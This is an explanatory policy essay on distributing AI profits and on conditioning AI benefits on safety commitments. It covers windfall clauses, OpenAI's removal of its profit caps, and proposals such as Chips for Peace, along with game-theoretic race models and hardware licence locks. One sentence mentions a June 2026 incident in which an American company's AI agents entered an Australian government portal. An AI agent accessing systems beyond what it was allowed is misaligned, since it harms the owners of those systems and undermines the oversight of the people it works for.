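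Shares give their holder a part of the company's growth without a yearly dispute over its accounts. They may produce no cash for years, because a company that reinvests all its profits pays no dividend, and the holder would have to sell shares to raise cash. Buying a large stake is also expensive. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many companies have defences against any buyer who acquires more than 10% to 15% of the shares, and that an American government that seized shares would have to pay compensation. A fund that wants income rather than control could accept non-voting shares, which managers would probably resist less.

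A plan negotiated through the OECD is the closest governments have come to sharing taxes on such profits. It covers companies with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. Countries where the customers live could tax a quarter of the profit beyond that margin. If a company earned $10 billion on revenue of $40 billion, $6 billion would lie above the margin, and those countries could tax $1.5 billion of it. At a tax rate of 20% they would collect $300 million, divided according to sales, so a country with few paying customers would get very little. The plan needs a treaty that has not taken effect, and the Trump administration withdrew US support for it in January 2025.

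A global fund can spread money more widely, but someone has to pay into it. Compulsory contributions from governments have kept the ozone fund going, while the Cali Fund is nearly empty because it relies on voluntary contributions from companies. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a proposal for American policy, suggests that the US government could set its payments to other states as a percentage of the profits of an index of AI companies. Shifting profit between companies in the index would then not change the payment.

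### What $40 billion in revenue would yield

Press reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion, an unaudited figure that projects recent sales over a full year. The table applies three rates to $40 billion: the 0.1% that the Cali Fund asks of companies, the 0.77% that the Plant Treaty charges on certain seed sales, and Amodei's 3%. The third column uses the $4.2 million cost of running the shared 64-chip centre for three years.

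| Rate | Yearly income | 64-chip centres it could fund | People it could give a $20-a-month subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $40 million | 9 | 167,000 |
| 0.77% | $308 million | 73 | 1.3 million |
| 3% | $1.2 billion | 285 | 5 million |

The middle sum, $308 million, is close to the roughly $320 million that the ozone regime's Multilateral Fund has to spend each year. A well-run programme could use it to pay for computing centres at universities across Africa or for training data in dozens of neglected languages. It could not replace wages for many people, however. At $10,000 a person, it would provide one year of support to about 31,000 people who had lost their jobs. Divided among everyone alive, it comes to less than four cents each.

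### Dividing the money between countries

The rule for dividing the money matters as much as the amount. Suppose a distributor has the $170.8 billion from the Windfall Clause example. An equal split among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each country $885 million, which is about $88,000 for every inhabitant of Tuvalu and about 60 cents for every Indian. An equal split among all people would give each person about $21. Splitting the money only among the tenth of humanity living on less than $3 a day would give each of them roughly $210, which is over two months' income for most of them.

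O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three kinds of distributor without choosing between such rules. One is a fund whose experts give grants to the most cost-effective projects, another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and the third is a body that pays for AI work on goals such as health. The expert fund would probably do the most good per dollar, but nearly all its grants might go to the poorest countries, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest guaranteeing every country something to keep political support. They also suggest barring managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country, and letting an outside party sue the fund for misusing money.

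The company's home government could still tax the profits first, since a private contract can't prevent that, and it would spend the revenue mostly on its own citizens. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a fair global tax replace the clause, with an independent body deciding whether a given tax qualifies. They concede that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and are easier to enforce. They argue for a private promise because companies can make one now, whereas they see little political prospect of a tax that shares the income worldwide.

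### What shareholders could object to

Directors have to act in the company's interest, so a promise to give away billions looks vulnerable to a lawsuit. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts generally defer to directors' judgment but expect donations to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the tax-deduction limit for corporate gifts, which is 10% of taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of owing about $488 billion a year from 2060 on, and put the present cost of the promise at $649 million. (They multiply each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. Dividing by 1.1 instead, the usual way to discount at 10%, gives about $1.1 billion.) Either figure is large for a donation but small for a company that investors expect to dominate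 the world economy.

In return, the company might attract idealistic staff and face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation. The report gives a precedent from 1946, when a company that had made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo feared criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the profits.

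Some critics reply that shareholders are not a small rich group. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* discusses the argument that index funds and pension funds spread the profits of large companies widely, so a clause that let the chief executive direct the donations would concentrate those profits. This argument is a good reason to give the money to an independent distributor, but a weaker reason to leave the profits with shareholders, because share ownership is very unequal even in the United States and most people in poor countries own no shares.

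Investors might also prefer a competitor that has made no such promise. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay the distributor in shares that rank behind those of new investors, which would make it easier to raise money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) modelled companies racing to build transformative AI and found that they would often gain by signing a windfall clause, especially when the race was dangerous. By the end of 2025, however, no leading developer had announced signing one.

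### Could anyone enforce it?

Once a windfall has appeared, the sum due can be calculated from the company's accounts, and a court can order the company to pay it. The company will have a strong incentive to avoid paying. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike warned in 2020, in a critique later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, that a company with $11 trillion in annual profit could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape. Under the illustrative schedule it would owe just under $2 trillion, so it would make sense to spend at most that much. But if the drafters had a budget of $10 million, the company could still outspend them by nearly 200,000 to one. A reader of the post replied that extra lawyers eventually stop helping. That is surely true, but the company could also spend the money on lobbying to change the law.

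Evasion before the windfall is harder to deal with. Suppose a signatory sells its most promising technology for $100 billion to a company that has not signed, and the buyer later earns $2 trillion a year from it. The seller's profit stays below the first threshold, so the distributor gets nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that shareholders gain nothing from such a sale, because the clause would apply to the sale price. This works if the price reflects the whole windfall, but an early buyer will pay much less, since most promising technologies never produce a windfall.

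A contract could forbid such sales. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law by a law student, gives reasons to doubt that this would help much. A court would have to estimate what the distributor had lost, and a judge who thought a windfall was "remote speculation" would award nothing for it. The court also would not take the technology back from a buyer who had acted in good faith. The parties could agree on a huge payment for any breach, but English courts refuse to enforce penalties that are out of proportion to the interest they protect. The same student's *England & Wales & Windfalls* also raises concerns about enforcing duties of good faith, which O'Keefe and colleagues count among the protections against moving profits to a sister company.

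The student's most useful suggestion is to promise shares instead of money. English courts treat some shares as unique, so they are more likely to order a company to transfer them than to award damages.

### OpenAI's cap

OpenAI made a related promise in 2019, when it created a company controlled by its original nonprofit to raise money from investors. Returns were capped, at 100 times the amount invested for first-round investors, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

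OpenAI changed the promise before any investor was close to the limit. Press reports in 2023 said that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a limit of 100 times the original investment to more than 600 times within a decade. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would abolish the caps. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not with many strong competitors. Investors also had leverage, since SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on a restructuring.

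OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new company with ordinary shares, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It will receive more shares if their price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, though OpenAI didn't announce how many. The Foundation said it would spend $25 billion, starting with health and protection against the risks of AI.

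The exchange was not simply a loss for the public. Suppose the caps would have given investors and staff the first $200 billion and the nonprofit everything beyond that. The figures leave out the extra shares.

| Total paid out over the company's life | To the nonprofit under the caps | To the Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | nothing | $39 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
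| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |

The Foundation does better if the company is moderately successful and much worse if there is a windfall, the case the caps were meant for. It also got an asset it could value and sell immediately, but new share issues can reduce its stake. If the company increased the number of shares by a quarter and sold all the new ones to others, the Foundation's 26% would fall to 20.8%.

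The people who were supposed to benefit had no vote on this. The nonprofit's board and the two attorneys general acted for them, and none of them had to consult anyone outside the United States.

### Before or after the profits appear

An early promise has a low expected cost. If a company has a 1% chance of owing $170.8 billion in some future year, the expected cost for that year is $1.7 billion. Once the chance is 50%, the expected cost is $85 billion, and directors would find it much harder to justify signing. Under Delaware law, shareholders also generally have only three years from the signing to challenge the promise, so the deadline for challenging an early promise would probably have passed by the time payment was due.

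Waiting has advantages too. Governments would know who had become rich, who had lost work and how much money there was, and could design a tax to fit those facts. But they would then be taxing some of the most powerful companies in history, which could spend heavily on lobbying or threaten to leave.

OpenAI's case suggests that the form of an early promise matters more than its generosity. A company can renegotiate a promised share of distant profits while nobody depends on the money yet. It would be harder to take back shares that an independent fund already owns, or money that a third party holds in escrow until agreed conditions are met. A developer could issue 2% of its shares to such a fund today, without voting rights but with protection against dilution. The fund would have nothing if the company failed, but if the company earned $2 trillion a year before tax, the fund's part of the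 profit would be $40 billion. That is less than a quarter of what the Windfall Clause would bring in, but the fund would already own its shares.

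## Making AI benefits conditional on safety commitments

A government or company that shares chips, models or income could ask for safety in return. The recipient would keep its access to advanced AI, or its part of the proceeds, only as long as it regulated its own developers and stopped dangerous systems from spreading. The case for such a conditional benefit rests on four claims:

1. Some AI risks cross borders, so a country's own rules cannot fully protect it.
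2. Some states would stay outside an agreement that offered them nothing but safety.
3. Benefits can change their minds.
4. The states and companies that promise the benefits will deliver them.

The claim that AI risks cross borders is fairly secure. GovAI lists cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons among the risks, and in June 2026 an American company's agents entered an Australian government portal. But the claim doesn't cover every kind of harm. Biased hiring software, for example, mostly hurts people in the country that uses it, and fixing it doesn't require a treaty.

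States may stay outside a regime because they fear that common standards would hold back their young AI industries. Their absence matters only if someone in the country can build or run a dangerous system. That is true of few countries today, but the number will grow if training costs keep falling. A country with no developers of its own could also host data centres for companies that want to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

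Whether benefits can persuade a state to join a safety regime depends on what it could get without joining. Suppose a country values access to a frontier model at 50 and the burden of following the safety rules at 20. If only members get access, joining leaves it 30 better off. But if a free open-weight model would already give it 45, joining adds only 5, which is less than the burden, so it stays out. Open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so ordinary access is a weak inducement. Chips, computing time and money are stronger inducements because states can't download them.

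Delivering the promised benefits is the hardest part. A state that joins has to trust a few governments and companies to keep their word for years, even though these may become much more powerful in that time.

### What the proposals offer and ask

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group of states, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would make three commitments. First, they would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards, and monitor large computing providers to identify the developers those standards cover. Second, the states that gain most from AI would fund programmes to spread its benefits, especially to poorer members. Third, all members would keep high-risk systems from non-members through security rules for model weights and export controls on chips and cloud computing.

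Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting them, reserved computing power, training and cash. These benefits would compensate them for the burden of regulation, while export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. A central organisation would issue the standards, but each state would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and the strongest members would use their own intelligence services and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

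That threat depends on who controls the chips. In July 2024, when O'Keefe wrote, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, but China was already trying to build an independent one. He also expects the scheme to work best if private companies do most frontier development, because governments may be less willing to restrain their own projects.

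Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers how the US government could use such bargains to build a coalition like O'Keefe's or to protect the American lead. To protect the lead, the government could, for example, give competitors defensive AI systems if they stop certain high-risk development and don't steal model weights. A secure lead could give American developers time for safety work, though Justen concedes that they might instead advance too fast for their safety work to keep up.

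He distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which changes it. Money and monitored access to a model usually count as benefits, while model weights, offensive weapons and a veto over the development of new systems count as power. A small ally might adopt safety rules in return for benefits alone, but China would probably want a share of power before giving up its most advanced AI programme.

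Ho and colleagues suggest a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced systems and distribute them. Countries could earn membership by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. They also mention a tougher alternative, in which states would refuse AI imports from countries that an international body had not certified, much as they keep out flights from countries without ICAO certification.

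| | Chips for Peace | Justen's proposal | Frontier AI Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives | states that gain most from AI | the US government | a partnership of governments and companies |
| Who receives | members, especially poorer ones | allies and possibly competitors | underserved countries and members of a safety regime |
| What recipients promise | safety regulation and export controls | anything from controls on weaponised AI to ending a frontier programme | stricter regulation or limits on military AI |
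| What they risk by breaking the promise | frontier chips and software | benefits, sanctions or a deposit | access to the partnership's technology |

O'Keefe admits that nobody is close to knowing what an attractive and fair package of benefits would contain. He wants the likely recipients to help design it from the start.

### When sharing speeds up a race

Suppose a state that trails the leader has a 20% chance of winning a technological prize worth 100, and competing would cost it 25. It would lose 5 on average, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises the trailing state's chance to 30%, that state can expect to gain 5, so it enters the race. A payment of 10 for staying out would keep it out, provided it could not take the money and compete anyway.

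GovAI cites Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, on this danger. Their paper, a preliminary draft, reaches a more complicated result. Competing costs nothing in their model, and only the fear of a disaster holds states back. They assume the following:

- Two states want to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which the other can see, and the same fixed chance of moving up a level in each period.
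- In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3 the technology is safe.
- A disaster scores −1 for both states. Otherwise the winner scores 0 and the loser scores somewhere between 0 and −1. The size of that loss is called "enmity".
- The states cannot pay each other or make agreements. If several outcomes are possible, the analysis uses the one with the lowest risk of disaster.

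A simplified example with invented figures shows how the result arises. If the leader and the follower both wait, the follower loses the race 90% of the time when it is behind and 50% of the time when it has caught up. The follower can instead deploy. When it is behind, it can deploy only a version it barely understands, with a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster. When it has caught up, it can deploy a version it understands better, with a 45% chance of winning and a 5% chance of disaster. In either case, there is a 50% chance that nothing happens and the follower goes back to waiting.

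| Follower's average score | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Behind, waits | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| Behind, deploys | −0.34 | −0.47 |
| Caught up, waits | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Caught up, deploys | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Disaster risk it accepts, before and after catching up | 0%, then 5% | 20%, then 5% |

When enmity is moderate, helping the follower catch up makes it willing to take a risk it would otherwise avoid, but a follower with high enmity would take the risk anyway, and the help makes doing so safer. Stafford and colleagues find this pattern in the full model too, as long as the follower's simpler technology has a fair chance of working. Otherwise, the follower waits, no matter how much it dislikes losing.

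A donor would have to guess how desperate its rival is, and a wrong guess could make the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues therefore don't recommend simply helping the follower. They think reducing enmity may be more effective, and in their model it never increases the risk.

Sharing safety research can backfire in a similar way. In one low-enmity example from Stafford and colleagues, neither state used its most powerful version when each attempt carried more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Once the risk fell below about 17%, both used it at every stage, and the overall danger rose until further improvements reduced it again. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to share what they know only once they can make a dangerous weapons technology much safer.

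### Trading technology for staying out

In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) allow the two states to make a deal. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so its lead stays the same. In return, the follower does no research of its own. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. While the deal lasts, the leader can pursue the decisive breakthrough without competition, and the follower gets useful technology without paying for research. Accidents also become rarer because only one state is trying out new discoveries.

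Sharing technology can work better than paying money. Suppose the leader pays 2 a year to keep out the follower with a 30% chance of the prize. Each year the follower waits, it falls further behind and its chance drops by 3 percentage points. By the third year its chance is 24%, so competing is no longer worth the cost of 25, and the leader can safely stop paying. The follower has then received 4, less than the 5 it could have expected from competing at the start, so it will reject the deal if it foresees this. But if the leader shares enough technology to keep the follower's chance at 30%, the follower can still threaten to compete, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

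Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only cash payments work. They find that deals can sometimes hold even if the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research, or the follower can't see what the leader has discovered. They don't analyze the two problems together, although real rivals would probably face both.

The size of the lead matters too. In one example, the deal worked only when the leader was two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower preferred to race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader preferred not to share. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race less damaging, no gap worked, because the leader was no longer worried enough to share. This is discouraging for most countries, since a purely self-interested leader will share only with those that could threaten its position.

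The model also ends when one state makes the decisive breakthrough, and the leader does not share that last discovery. Justen worries that a state with extremely advanced AI might then be able to break almost any promise with few consequences, and that other states, expecting this, might refuse even deals they would otherwise like. He offers no solution, but one partial answer would be to deliver more of the benefits early, while the recipients can still respond to a broken promise.

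### Why neither side wants to go first

The same problem helped defeat the first plan to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. Ho and colleagues mention this authority as a possible model for their Collaborative. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. Each government wanted the sequence that would protect it if the other cheated. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

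In an AI bargain, the supplier fears that the recipient country will take the chips and then drop its safety rules, while the recipient fears that it will close its own AI programme, open its data centres to inspectors and get nothing in return. Suppose the supplier gives up 50 units of value by providing the benefits, and the recipient gives up 30 by taking on the safety duties. If they exchange these in five equal stages, the supplier risks only 10 units at a time and the recipient only 6.

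Justen suggests starting with steps that each side can reverse. For example, China could pause part of its frontier work without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. But a pause is only partly reversible, because researchers find other jobs and chips become outdated.

Delivering benefits in stages also has the same weakness as the ozone fund, because nothing is left to withhold after the last instalment. A continuing service avoids this, and a deposit could also help. If a state would save 12 by dropping its safety rules but lose 15 that it had placed with a neutral third party, it does better to keep the rules. Justen calls the deposit idea speculative, and it is hard to imagine a deposit large enough to restrain the United States or China.

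### Benefits the supplier can take back

A benefit that the supplier can withdraw protects it against a dishonest recipient, but leaves the recipient exposed to a dishonest supplier.

| Benefit | If the recipient breaks the deal | If the supplier breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the supplier's machines | the supplier ends access at once | the recipient loses a service it relies on |
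| Ordinary chips | the supplier can only stop new chips, parts and support | the recipient keeps the chips it has |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | the chips stop when the licence expires, if the lock works | the recipient may lose the use of its chips |
| Model weights | the supplier can only withhold later models | the recipient keeps the model it has |
| Money already paid | the supplier can only stop later payments | the recipient keeps the money |

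O'Keefe wants benefits that strengthen recipients without letting them leave the agreement with chips or model weights that would undermine it. Justen's suggestions include sharing models one to three generations old, models built for a single purpose such as healthcare, and access at reduced speed. A leak of an older model also matters less, because training costs fall and others can already match it much more cheaply.

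A supplier could enforce some of the terms through the chips themselves. A chip might need a new digital licence every month, or be designed not to work in training runs above an agreed size. The supplier could then send hardware abroad and still limit its use. But recipients would reasonably worry that the supplier could switch off their data centres during an unrelated dispute.

Shared control of the licence might reassure both the supplier and the recipient. Suppose they and a neutral body each hold a key, and any two keys can renew the licence. The supplier then cannot shut down the chips alone, and the recipient cannot keep them running alone after breaking the rules. Both sides would have to trust the neutral body, which decides disputed cases, and the mechanism that enforces the licence. A government that has the chips in its own buildings can spend years trying to break that mechanism,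 and O'Keefe says it is still unknown how well such mechanisms would resist a well-funded attacker.

### Writing the terms

A middle-income country with two large data centres and no frontier developer would need to know whether it could join the regime, what it would have to do, how others would check its compliance, when it would receive the benefits, how it could lose them, and how it could leave.

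A small group of like-minded countries can agree on membership and rules faster, but Ho and colleagues warn that the group may have more trouble bringing in others later. If China and the United States led separate groups, other countries could choose the one with lighter duties, and each group would have a reason to relax its rules to attract members. A single agreement that included both China and the United States would avoid this, but would be much harder to negotiate.

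A country's duties should match what it can do. It could identify the largest users of its data centres, require security checks, report serious incidents and refuse to host developers that are avoiding rules elsewhere. A country with frontier developers would also have to make them test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. O'Keefe would let each country set its own policy for models without such capabilities, which would spare most companies the burden.

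Inspectors would have to check both sides. They could look at how the country's data centres were being used and whether the supplier had delivered the promised computing hours on chips of the promised quality. Inspections can also affect a race between rivals. States that learn they are far apart may relax, but those that learn they are nearly level may take greater risks to get ahead.

The supplier could deliver benefits after each check on the recipient country's safety commitments, perhaps every three months. If the supplier missed a delivery, the country should be able to suspend its most burdensome duties without penalty. The ozone regime gives developing countries a limited form of this protection when promised support doesn't arrive.

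Except in an emergency, members should get a warning and a chance to correct the problem before their access is suspended. The supplier should not be the only judge of whether a suspension is justified. O'Keefe suggests that members may want procedures to restrain the more powerful states among them. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, foreign users could have lost access even if they had kept every promise. An agreement could let a government suspend a dangerous model but require it to keep an older one available, so that hospitals and public services could keep working.

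A country should have to give more than the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires before leaving, so that other members have time to respond. New deliveries would stop and its chip licences would expire, but its duty to protect any model weights it had received should continue after it left.

### Coercion and other objections

Critics can reasonably ask whether such an agreement is an offer or a threat. Suppose a country gains 40 units of benefit from chips it can buy freely, and the main suppliers then agree to sell only to members. If the country joins, it gets chips and other benefits worth 60 units in total but accepts duties that set it back 30 units, so it ends with 30. If it refuses, it gets nothing. It will join even though it was better off before the agreement, so its decision to join does not show that it gained.

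One reply is that countries have no right to expose others to serious danger, so it can be fair to make the sale of dangerous equipment conditional on safety. This justifies conditions that reduce the danger, but not demands that a country support the supplier's foreign policy or buy its cloud services. Basic internet connections and AI tools for healthcare should come without any of these conditions. GovAI considers digital infrastructure and development applications low-risk enough to start on now. Suppliers would lose some leverage over poor countries, but few of those countries could build a frontier system soon.

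Dependence is harder to avoid, because the threat to withdraw a benefit works only if the recipient would miss it. Training local engineers makes a country less dependent, but also makes it easier for the country to leave the agreement. Using several suppliers would help protect the country from one government's decision to cut it off, and the safety conditions would still have force if the suppliers agreed on when to suspend benefits.

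Sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues point out that it may be hard to stop others from imitating a widely used model or stealing its weights. Narrow models are safer to share, but a state considering its own frontier programme wants general-purpose systems or strong cyber tools. The benefits most likely to keep it in the agreement may therefore be the most dangerous to share.

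States might also speed up dangerous work to get a better deal, as Justen warns. If a government can receive more for stopping an AI programme than it spent on it, the agreement gives it a reason to start one. Payments based on population or income would remove that incentive, but would cost more because they would also go to countries that were never going to race.

### Whether the leading states want a bargain

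GovAI notes that leading states may not want to share valuable resources at all, and that their export controls mainly limit the spread of AI hardware. The main offers these states made in 2026 only partly fit that description, but they were not the kind of safety bargains O'Keefe has in mind.

The American chip deal with Qatar shows that a government can attach conditions to a very large supply of chips, but those conditions are mainly meant to keep the chips from unauthorised users. The American export programme is mainly meant to sell AI products. China offered training places to developing countries, but no published terms tie those places to the regulation of frontier AI. It is also unknown whether the United States or China promised the other anything in return for the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November.

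A government that expects to win the AI race comfortably has little reason to offer rivals benefits in exchange for restraint, as in Stafford and Trager's model. It might still do so to reassure a rival that would otherwise attack its data centres or gamble on unsafe systems. GovAI suggests that even an extremely dominant United States might offer its competitors limited, conditional benefits for the sake of stability. The offer would be more convincing if the United States made it before gaining such a large lead that it could withdraw the benefits without consequences.
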